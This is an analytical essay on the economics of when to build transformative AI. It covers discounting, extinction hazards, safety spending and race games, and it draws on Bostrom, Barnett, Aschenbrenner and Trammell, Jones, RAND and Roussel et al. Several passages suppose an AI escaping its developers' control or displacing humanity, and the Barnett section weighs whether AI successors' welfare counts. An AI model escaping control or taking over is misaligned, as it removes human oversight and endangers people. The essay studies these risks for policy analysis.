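Time preference also weakens the case for waiting on behalf of future generations. One planner cares about humanity's long-term survival, faces a background extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, and expects the future after a successful launch to be so valuable that the years before it hardly matter. Without time preference, this planner waits 39 years for the risk at launch to fall from 50% to 1%. With a rate of time preference (ρ) of 1%, the wait drops to 16 years and the risk at launch is 10%. With a ρ of 3%, the wait is 7.5 years and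 the risk is 24%, close to what a planner who counts only people alive today would choose.

All these waiting times assume a constant discount rate. Ramsey's reason for using one was that people who discount the next fifty years more steeply than later periods will make plans that their successors, who discount their own next fifty years just as steeply, will want to change. Bostrom sees a similar danger in plans to launch AI. People who dread an immediate risk may agree to launch in ten years, then want to postpone it again when the date arrives. He compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Planners who discount this way could postpone the launch indefinitely, even if every generation agreed that it should eventually happen.

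### With no discounting at all

If welfare counts equally in every year, total welfare is infinite and the planner can't compare totals in the usual way. Ramsey avoided this by adding up how far each year falls short of the highest attainable level of welfare, which he called Bliss. In Jones's model with γ = 2, Bliss is the ceiling of 7. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the shortfalls add up to 50 units. An immediate singularity would remove them, a gain equal to about seven years of welfare at the ceiling. Extinction would lose 7 units every year for ever. Because that loss is infinite and the gain is finite, the planner accepts no risk of extinction in exchange for greater wealth.

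This conclusion assumes that humanity would otherwise survive for ever. Suppose instead that other dangers pose a 0.1% annual risk of extinction and that the population is stable. Even with no pure time preference, the effective discount rate is then 0.1%, and the cutoff for a singularity is 0.7%. If the AI would also permanently halve that risk, the cutoff would rise to about 50%. With a pure time preference of 1%, the same reduction in risk would give a cutoff of only 9%. Someone who gives full weight to future generations therefore has good reason to build a risky AI if it would make civilisation much safer afterwards.

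Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made the classic argument for putting safety before speed. If an advanced civilisation could settle the local supercluster of galaxies and support ten billion biological humans around each star, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. An existential catastrophe would lose far more, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last for years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

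He added that some discounting would not change his claim that delay wastes an enormous amount of value. But the length of delay that a gain in safety justifies depends much more on the discount rate, ρ. When success is otherwise nearly certain, a gain of one percentage point in safety justifies a delay of about 0.01/ρ years, which is ten years at a ρ of 0.1%, one year at 1% and four months at 3%. It justifies a delay of ten million years only if ρ is no more than about one part in a billion a year.

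A lasting extinction hazard has the same effect as pure time preference. If the chance of catastrophe stayed at Ord's 1 in 6 per century, a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would justify about five and a half years of delay. Bostrom's figure of ten million years therefore holds only if the planner doesn't discount and civilisation becomes almost perfectly safe. But a patient planner can favour waiting without accepting that figure. The 9.5-year wait in the launch-date table lowers extinction risk from 50% to 19%, or about one percentage point every four months, which is far faster than the one point every five and a half years needed to justify waiting.

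In the same paper, Bostrom said that people who count only existing lives must balance safety against speed. On their view, extinction would mainly cut about 40 years from each current life, unless new technology would have arrived soon enough to let people live much longer. He thought the chance of longer life gave them a strong reason to want rapid progress, an idea he later developed in his timing models.

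### Whether AI successors would count

*Astronomical Waste* treats extinction as the loss of all potential future value. That is right for an asteroid that leaves the Earth lifeless, but an AI that killed or displaced humanity might build its own civilisation. If the members of that civilisation were conscious, their welfare might count too.

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett uses this point to argue against long delays. He considers three moral views. On the first, what matters is the total welfare of all conscious beings. On the second, the survival of the human species has special value, and on the third, people alive today come first. He argues that a long delay to make AI safer is clearly beneficial only on the second view, which he finds the least convincing. On the first, AI successors might be as valuable as human ones, and on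 the third, delay deprives people of medical advances that could save their lives.

Let s be the value of a future run by AI successors, as a fraction of the value of a human one. Preventing a takeover then saves only 1 − s of the future's value. If s is 0.9, Bostrom's ten million years shrinks to one million, and if s is 0.99, to 100,000. On the undiscounted view, the argument for delay therefore fails only if the successors' future would be almost exactly as good as ours, or better. Barnett's case needs that stronger claim, and not only the claim that AI successors would have some welfare.

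Barnett's side can reply that nobody knows whether s is above or below 1, so there is no reason to assume a human future would be better. Defenders of delay can answer that humans at least care about happiness, friendship and other things that make life good, whereas an AI that escaped its developers' control might care about none of them and might not be conscious. Neither side has much evidence. Without discounting, changing the estimate of s from 0.99 to 1.01 turns a reason to wait 100,000 years into an equally large reason not to wait, so the calculation is a weak basis for policy for or against delay.

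Uncertainty is some reason for a shorter delay. Researchers might be able to use a few years to learn whether AI systems are conscious and what they want, and those years would be a tiny part of a future lasting billions of years. People who count only existing lives would have to weigh that knowledge against the deaths that occur during the delay.

### Danger as a source of impatience

So far the planner has chosen a discount rate and then assessed the danger. *The Paradox of Doom*, by Growiec and Prettner, argues that the danger also changes the rate. People who think extinction has become more likely have more reason to enjoy what they can now, because they may not be alive later. Having children protects a family line against one member's death but not against everyone's. The paper concludes that greater danger makes people more impatient and so less willing to pay for protection against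 it.

Suppose ρ is 1%, the population is stable and welfare per person is constant. The future is then worth 91 years of current welfare if the extinction hazard is 0.1% a year, but only 33 if it is 2%. Consistent with the paradox, a policy that permanently cuts the hazard by 0.1 percentage points adds about nine years of current welfare in the safer world and only about one in the more dangerous world.

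Halving the hazard has the opposite result, adding about four years in the safer world and 17 in the more dangerous one. People facing greater danger therefore have less reason to pay for a fixed percentage-point reduction, but can have more reason to pay for a fixed proportional reduction. Safety research that fixes a common cause of failure may work more like a proportional reduction.

Growiec and Prettner allow an exception where people believe that a measure such as a pause would lower the risk, since that belief would also make them more patient. The exception covers many of the cases that matter, because few people would support a costly pause unless they expected it to work. The result is theoretical, and the paper doesn't test whether people who learn about extinction risk save less or plan less far ahead.

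The paradox also applies mainly to state risk, which continues year after year. If AI's danger comes all at once at launch, it lowers the chance that anyone enjoys the years afterwards, but it lowers that chance equally for all of them. A 20% launch risk reduces the expected value of a year by a fifth, whether that year comes a decade or a millennium after the launch.

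## Safety spending, and whether faster growth makes survival likelier

Besides slowing AI, a society can reduce the danger by spending money on safety or changing the pace of technology as a whole. The economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Aschenbrenner argue that slowing all technology would usually be a mistake, even for someone who cared only about humanity's survival, because faster progress shortens the time spent at dangerous levels of technology and makes people rich enough to pay for safety.

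### Hurrying through a dangerous period

Suppose today's technology carries a 0.2% chance of extinction every year, and another hundred years of progress would end the danger. The chance of surviving those hundred years is e^(−0.2), or 82%. If technology advanced twice as fast, the danger would end after fifty years, and the chance of surviving until then would be 90%. If technology stopped advancing, the danger would never end, and the chance of surviving a thousand years would be 14%.

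The example assumes that the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The total hazard over all future time is then

X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. The second integral adds up the hazard level by level. Humanity spends less time at each level when Ȧ is higher, so every part of the sum shrinks. The chance of long-run survival is e^(−X). If technology never becomes safe enough for X to be finite, extinction is certain sooner or later, and speed can't make the odds any worse.

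In this model, faster progress raises the chance of long-run survival even when the next levels of technology are more dangerous than today's. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year for fifty years, 0.5% a year for the next fifty, and zero after that. The chance of survival is 74.1%, and a leap that skips the first ten years of progress raises it to 74.8%. But the leap also brings the more dangerous period forward. The chance of surviving the first 80 years is 79% with the leap and 82% without it, and the leap doesn't improve the odds of having survived until after year 98. On survival alone, a planner who discounts heavily, or who counts only people now alive, would therefore reject the leap.

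### Why richer societies may choose to be safer

So far there is no reason to expect that technology will ever become safe. Aschenbrenner and Trammell find one in people's willingness to pay for safety. In the December 2024 version of their paper, A is also the most that people could consume, and x is the share that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending it or by banning technologies that are productive but risky. The hazard rate is

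δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

where δ̄ is a constant. For a given x, better technology always means more danger. But because β is larger than α, a society that keeps its consumption constant and puts every further gain into safety becomes safer over time.

A planner who sets safety spending to maximise discounted welfare spends nothing at first, because people are poor, so extra consumption is worth a lot and the future is worth less than it will be later. Meanwhile, the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, a year of life gains value relative to extra consumption, and eventually the planner starts spending on safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have used it to describe pollution, which often gets worse as a poor country grows and improves once it is rich.

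In the paper's simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 2%, and today's hazard is 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks at about 0.18% a year, about 25 years from now. Humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

The hazard declines very slowly after its peak. With α = 1 and β = 2, it eventually falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve, and over nine tenths of the total future hazard comes after the peak. In the long run x also falls by 1.2% a year, until people give up almost everything they could have consumed. They still get richer, by 0.8% a year, but it is hard to imagine a real society accepting this for centuries.

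Survival also requires γ to be above 1. At γ = 1 the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, too slowly for the total hazard over time to stay finite, and below 1 the hazard settles at a constant level. The same property of utility, γ above 1, made Jones's planner cautious about AI.

The result holds at any positive discount rate when γ is above 1, so the planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future. Aschenbrenner and Trammell find that a permanent rise in the level of technology affects safety policy and survival about as much as an equal proportional cut in the discount rate. Making everyone 10% richer is roughly comparable to lowering the rate from 2% to 1.8%. Faster growth in the future can also make people more careful today, since they have more to lose.

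### How the argument has changed since 2020

Aschenbrenner's original model had two sectors, one producing consumption goods, C, and the other safety goods, H. Workers and scientists could move between them. The hazard was proportional to C^ε/H^β, so consumption raised the danger and safety goods lowered it. If ε was well above β and research got harder quickly, extinction was unavoidable. With a smaller gap between ε and β, growth raised the danger at first and then lowered it. In *Securing Posterity*, an article for general readers in Works in Progress, he put the conclusion more simply, writing that stagnation is risky and growth leads to safety.

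The philosopher David Thorstad objected that new technology, rather than consumption, probably drives the worst risks. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers Aschenbrenner's model the best argument that the present danger is temporary, but thinks it gives no strong reason to expect such risks to fall. The 2024 version makes the hazard depend directly on technology. Aschenbrenner and Trammell believe this meets the objection, but it does so only partly, because the planner must still be able to make technology safer by giving up consumption. If a handful of companies can build a deadly AI, lower consumption everywhere else may not help.

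The 2024 version also added a model of transition risk and the argument about hurrying, which does not depend on safety policy. Its main claim was that faster progress typically makes a catastrophe less likely. In the newest version, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a growth rate that minimises total risk, which they say is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster progress raises consumption and lowers total risk until growth reaches that rate, after which it raises both.

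### When speed itself is dangerous

The argument for hurrying concerns state risk, but much of the danger from AI is transition risk, which may depend on how fast developers move. Suppose transformative AI is ten years away at today's speed, and humanity would be safe once it was developed. Suppose also that other dangers carry a hazard of 0.1% a year until then, and that AI development adds 1% a year at today's speed. This added hazard rises with the square of the speed, because a faster developer has less time to notice and fix problems.

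| Speed of development | Years to finish | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 5 | 19% |
| Today's | 10 | 10% |
| About a third of today's | 32 | 6% |
| A tenth of today's | 100 | 10% |
| Zero | never | certain in the end |

A third of today's speed is the safest choice, because going any slower adds more danger from other causes than it removes from AI. According to the newest version of the paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), going too fast can add to the total danger, but stopping is never safest if existing technology already carries some risk. That is true in the example, yet the right policy is still to slow down by two thirds. If the hazard from AI at today's speed were only 0.1% a year, today's speed would be the safest.

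In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model, the hazard increases with the speed of growth raised to a power ζ. Without any safety policy, faster growth lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. At ζ = 1, speed makes no difference because each step is equally dangerous whenever it happens, as in Jones's one-off gamble. The table uses ζ = 2.

A planner who is already paying for safety can benefit from faster progress at much higher values of ζ, up to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values used in the simulation. When progress is faster and each year more dangerous, the planner spends more on safety each year, and the same effort protects against several new technologies at once. Aschenbrenner and Trammell give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many laboratories are running risky experiments, but each laboratory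 needs its own protective equipment. AI safety involves both kinds of work. A published method for detecting deception could serve every developer, but each new model needs its own tests, and testers have less time for each one if models arrive faster.

The model also changes the speed of every technology by the same proportion, but an AI pause would leave vaccines, clean energy and most other research alone. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that speeding up some technologies and discouraging others may reduce risk more than changing the pace of everything. Their simulation suggests that delaying all technology by one year would lower the chance of survival by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If a year's pause in AI alone cut the risk at launch from 10% to 9%, the gain would be about ten times as large as that loss.

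### Safety work that takes calendar time

Faster growth is also more dangerous if safety doesn't speed up with everything else. Suppose researchers need 20 years to learn how to control a powerful AI, however fast the AI itself improves, and an uncontrolled one carries a 2% risk of extinction each year. If the AI arrives in 15 years, it goes uncontrolled for five years, and the total risk is about 10%. If it arrives in 10 years, it goes uncontrolled for 10, and the risk is about 18%.

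Aschenbrenner and Trammell give a more extreme case of their own, in which the hazard is proportional to technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time. The hazard from a given level of technology therefore falls as time passes. Humanity has some chance of surviving if technology grows like the square root of time, but if it grows faster, like time to the power of 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and extinction is certain.

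People disagree about how well this describes AI. Commenters in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, raised an argument associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wei Dai, two early writers on AI risk. Both think safe AI takes longer to build than unsafe AI and the work is harder to divide among many researchers, so extra money and staff speed up the dangerous work more. But AI systems may soon do much of the safety research themselves, as Bostrom expects once a superintelligent system is ready for study. Safety would then depend on the level of technology, as the argument for hurrying requires.

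Another commenter asked why the graphs in the first draft covered hundreds of years, when people who discuss AI risk usually think in decades. The timescale matters most for the argument from wealth. Twenty years of 2% growth makes people about 50% richer. With γ = 2, that raises the value of a year of life from six years of consumption to about nine, so people would pay somewhat more for safety, but not nearly enough to change the danger from a technology due within those 20 years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes instead that if transformative AI could come soon, putting safety technologies first for several years could be quite valuable.

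### When the danger never falls or nobody is in charge

If the hazard never falls towards zero, the speed of progress doesn't affect whether humanity eventually dies out, but it can greatly affect when. A world that stops advancing at a hazard of 0.1% a year lasts 1,000 years on average, while one that moves on to technologies with a permanent hazard of 1% a year lasts about 100. Aschenbrenner and Trammell acknowledge that faster progress can shorten humanity's life expectancy in this way when γ is below 1. Powerful AI might carry such a permanent hazard if every later system could also escape control, or if cheap copies allowed any small group to cause a catastrophe. It might instead lower the hazard permanently, by defending against pandemics or monitoring other AI systems. Nobody knows which is more likely, and the case for hurrying depends on the second outcome being possible.

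The argument from wealth also depends on somebody setting safety policy for everyone. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that low consumption is not what makes the world dangerous. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear falling behind or being conquered, and may keep doing so however rich they become. If they could solve that problem, he thought, the world could clearly have both high consumption and very little existential risk.

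This objection fits AI better than most technologies, since a few rival companies and states control the leading systems. Wealth may still restrain rivals, as *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026) finds that racers whose consumption grows as they race eventually stop once they are rich enough, though often not when a planner would want them to. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings human-level AI sooner, while the effect on the danger reverses once the market passes a certain size.

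Aschenbrenner and Trammell acknowledge that badly designed policy could weaken or reverse their result, and they cite Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who find that governments spend far too little on these risks. They also warn against using their paper to oppose AI regulation. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

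Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that developers will build advanced AI and asks what people should pay to make it less dangerous. A person has income y, spends z of it on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability δ(z), which falls as spending rises. If V is the discounted utility of the rest of the person's life, the best level of spending satisfies

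u′(c) = −δ′(z) × V.

The left side is what the person loses by consuming one dollar less, and the right side is the value of the extra safety that the dollar buys. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the same condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V/(u′(c) × c),

where η is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending. The last term is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. At $10 million for a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, it is about 180. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income.

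V includes only the person's own future. Even selfish people pay a great deal to avoid small risks of death, and extinction would kill them, so the case for spending doesn't depend on concern for future generations or on a very low discount rate.

Jones compares the problem with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Americans responded by cutting back their activity, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. If they paid at the same rate to avoid a 1% risk from AI, they would give up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade. He points out that nobody has shown the 4% to be the right amount. The response does show that people will accept large losses when they believe their lives are at risk.

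In Jones's main case, the danger arrives after ten years, the risk without any safety spending is 1%, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Jones finds that the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until then, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. When he changes one assumption at a time, the best share of GDP ranges from 5.9%, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation as large as their own. Across 10 million simulations with random values for the uncertain quantities, the best share averages 8.1%. It is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because in those the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

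These shares are too high for a risk of 1%. Someone who gives up 15.8% of consumption for ten years loses about $88,000. In return, their risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The error arises because Jones values a life at 180 times consumption, which is the ratio for a single year's consumption. Each period in his model lasts ten years, so the ratio should be about 18. The table shows how the best share changes when all ten years of cost are counted and his other assumptions stay the same.

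| Extinction risk before any spending | Best yearly share of GDP by Jones's formula | Best yearly share with the full cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the full cost included, selfish people should start spending on safety once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and should spend 15.8% of GDP if the risk is 10%. If they also care about one future generation, a 1% risk justifies spending 4.9% of GDP. The simulations contain the same error, so optimal spending should be zero in more than 33% of them.

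The selfish case for safety spending still holds, but only if the danger is larger than Jones assumed. Many AI researchers think it is. In a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 of them, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although these estimates were not specifically for the next ten years.

The zeros in the table also depend on a guess about how much safety the first dollar buys. At a risk of 1%, Jones's formula for δ(z) implies that it buys about 42 cents' worth, so it isn't worth spending. If the field has neglected some cheap and effective precautions, the first dollar could buy far more. With η = 0.01, the calculation gives 1.8% for a single year and still gives about 0.18% a year when spread over ten years, or roughly $50 billion a year for the United States. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically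 on reducing existential risks of every kind, though Aschenbrenner and Trammell think the true figure was much higher, because regulation also reduces people's consumption.

### Whether to build when safety is for sale

Jones's spending model has no option to leave AI unbuilt, so a level of safety spending could be optimal in the model even if building AI is a mistake. Combining it with his earlier growth model shows how the option to spend on safety affects the choice of whether to build AI. This example assumes γ = 2, a discount rate of 2%, and growth of 10% with AI and 2% without it. It also assumes that AI doesn't lengthen lives and that the danger comes at the end of the first ten years.

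Without safety spending, the planner builds if the risk is below 5.9%. This cutoff is higher than the 4.9% for an immediate gamble because people first enjoy ten years of fast growth. If the planner can also buy safety on the terms of Jones's main case, in which money can remove half of the risk, the cutoff rises to 8.9%. At that level of risk, the planner would spend 29% of GDP a year for the whole decade to bring the risk down to 5.0%. At an initial risk of 10%, even the best safety programme leaves too much risk, so the planner does not build.

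The decision to build depends most on how much of the risk spending can't remove. If spending could remove all of the danger at the same rate, the planner would build the AI however dangerous it was at the start, and would give up more than half of GDP for ten years if necessary. If spending could remove none of it, the cutoff would stay at 5.9%. Two people who agree about today's risk can therefore disagree about building if only one of them thinks safety research can solve the problem.

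The higher cutoff applies only if someone spends the money. A planner who approves an AI with an 8% risk because they expect a large safety programme has made a mistake if the programme never follows. Private developers may not pay for one, since most of the benefit would go to other people. Jones thinks the outcome without government action is almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

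## Single-decision race games: when stopping alone does not pay

A government can tax AI chips or ban dangerous projects only within its own reach, and companies elsewhere can carry on. Opponents of national bans and pauses build on this fact. Their case, the race argument, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies or states will soon be able to build transformative AI.
2. Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
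3. We would be much worse off if a rival gained that advantage than if we did.
4. Our rivals will go ahead whatever we do.
5. Therefore, we should build it as fast as we can, even at some risk of catastrophe.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list nearly the same premises to attack the conclusion. They quote Aschenbrenner, who had moved from growth models to AI forecasting and wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In March 2026, The Free Press introduced Tyler Cowen's essay *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* by warning that the government may be tempted to slow down but America's enemies won't.

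The claim that stopping alone is futile can mean three things. One is that racing is the better choice whatever rivals do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying that a unilateral American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

People who argue against stopping alone may also mean that it would make nobody safer. Responding to a bill against superintelligence, the technology think tank ITIF objects that an American ban would leave the underlying risks in place (*Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness*, 2026). ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban, partly agrees. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* concedes that banning new data centres in the United States alone would not stop superintelligence.

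Or they may mean that governments will never agree to stop. The historian Niall Ferguson sees little sign of an arms-control agreement for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). When a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, Cowen answered "Not much". In *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026), Pethokoukis attributes his doubts partly to political polarisation, AI's potential benefits and competition with China. Yet in the same week he wrote that fear of self-improving AI might lead to a slowdown.

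These claims can be true or false separately. A country that stops alone might make the world safer but leave itself worse off, and governments might refuse an agreement that would benefit them all. In the simplest race games, the question is whether a country gains by racing. Answering it requires an assumption about how much danger a country removes by stopping alone, and that assumption largely determines the result.

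### RAND's game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up by neglecting safety. One country is certain to develop AGI first, and it receives a payoff of A. The other receives a smaller payoff of B from using the technology later.

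If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either country races, both pay a cost c, which stands for the expected harm from accidents, misuse or war. A country then does better by racing against a careful rival if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the value of a better chance of coming first. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, it is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The table gives one country's expected payoff when the cost is just below 12 and when it is just above 12.

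| | Cost of 10 | Cost of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 72 | 67 |
| Both race | 60 | 55 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 48 | 43 |

If racing lowers a racer's payoff by 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If it lowers the payoff by 15, the game is a coordination game, because racing is better only when the rival also races. Before any reduction, a lone racer's payoff is 82, compared with 70 for each player when both stop. If a catastrophe simply reduced both players' payoffs to zero, the game would change from one type to the other when racing alone carried about a 15% chance of catastrophe, because 85% of 82 is about 70. Some estimates of the risk are above 15% and others are below it.

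In both columns, a country whose rival races gains 12 by racing too. It would gain the same 12 if the cost were 1,000, because Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries bear the full cost as soon as either one races. A country therefore can't reduce its cost by holding back alone. Since the game assumes that one country's restraint leaves the danger unchanged, it can't be used as evidence for that claim.

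Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. Suppose that one racer causes a loss of 15 and two cause a loss of 30. Against a racing rival, a country would get 43 by holding back and 40 by racing. Against a careful rival, it would get 70 by holding back and 67 by racing. Holding back would then be better in both cases, even with the prizes and odds of winning unchanged.

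A smaller correction is needed because the full cost applies even if the careful country reaches AGI first. If the danger came only from a racer that won, a lone racer would create an expected cost of 0.7c, since it wins 70% of the time. Racing would then be the dominant choice for c up to about 17 instead of 12. But if c were above 40, a country would do better to hold back even against a racing rival.

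A coordination game doesn't guarantee restraint either. In RAND's version, racing always brings an extra 12, and holding back avoids a loss of c only if the rival also holds back. A country should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 12/c chance that its rival will too. If the loss is 15, it would have to be 80% confident, and if the loss is 60, only 20%. With the smaller loss, two governments that both wanted restraint could easily end up racing because neither was sure enough that the other would hold back.

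In this game, holding back means building AGI more carefully, because one of the two countries always builds it. The game therefore can't be used to judge whether they should agree to build nothing.

### When the winner's own care sets the risk

In a game modeled by Roussel and colleagues, most of them philosophers, the risk of catastrophe depends on which country wins. Two of the team work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. A state that "pauses" takes every precaution and can't cause a catastrophe. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure the team bases on surveys of AI researchers.

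A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both sides. W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. Another parameter, σ, measures how much the outcome depends on chance. For two equally capable states, a lone racer's chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−0.15/σ)),

which is 82% when σ = 0.1. The state that pauses still wins 18% of the time.

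With W = 1, two states that both pause get 0.5 each. A state that races while its rival pauses gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 when C exceeds about 1.6. A mutual pause is therefore stable if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.

Pausing is much harder to justify when the rival is racing. A state that pauses gets a payoff of 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15C, compared with 0.425 − 0.15C if it races, so pausing is better only when C is above about 8.9. A lone pause does make the world safer, because it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 12.3%. But it also lowers the pausing state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%, and reducing the risk by 2.7 percentage points is worth that loss only if a catastrophe would be extremely bad.

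Between the two thresholds, the best choice depends on how much each state trusts the other.

| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | How sure a state must be that its rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 1 | it races even if certain |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 9 | it pauses anyway |

Roussel and colleagues then let one state lead the other, which produces four regions. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", the states could stably both race or both pause, so each needs confidence in the other. In "Safe Harmony", the only stable outcome is for both to pause. In "Subversion", the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. The table shows where each region falls in terms of C.

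| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

If a leader with an 88% chance of winning pauses alone while the laggard keeps racing, its chance of winning falls to 62%. The chance of catastrophe also falls, from 15% to under 6%, because the more careful state still usually wins. The claim that stopping alone changes nothing is weakest for a state that is well ahead, which is how many Americans who make the race argument describe the United States.

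The threshold for a lone pause depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured. If σ is 0.2, a lone pause between equals is worthwhile once C exceeds 2.2 instead of 8.9, because cutting corners helps the racer less. If σ is 0.05, C has to exceed 53. The threshold for a mutual pause varies much less, and with equal states and a 15% risk it never rises above 2.3, however much racing improves the odds of winning. A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds. At W = 0.7 and σ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.8 for a mutual pause and 5.9 for a lone one.

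The word "pause" is misleading because a state that pauses in this game still builds superintelligence and may still win. Suppose a pausing state builds nothing. A lone pause would then never benefit the state, since its rival would be certain to win and the danger would be no smaller. A mutual pause would leave no winner. If a state thinks that outcome is no better than losing, it will race against a pausing rival unless C exceeds 5.7. If it values the outcome at 0.5, the threshold is 2.3. A true moratorium may therefore require a good deal more fear of catastrophe than a pause in the original game, where the figure is 1.6.

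Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But a government gives up very little by signing a declaration, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. None of these events shows how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race, which is what C measures.

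### More teams, more hostility and more information

Both games derive from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity.

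If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, every team chooses the same level of safety in equilibrium. Cutting safety slightly, by ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and a win is worth se more to it than a rival's win. The same cut adds a disaster risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Setting gain equal to loss gives s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is

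1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least en. The danger rises with the number of teams and with their enmity, and falls as capability becomes more important than cutting corners.

How much risk a team takes depends on what it knows about the other teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. When all the teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level can be at most its lead divided by e, because if it took more care, the second team would gain by choosing a lower safety level to overtake it. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1.

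| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity and on μ. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public.

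More teams usually raise the chance of disaster, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. At μ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

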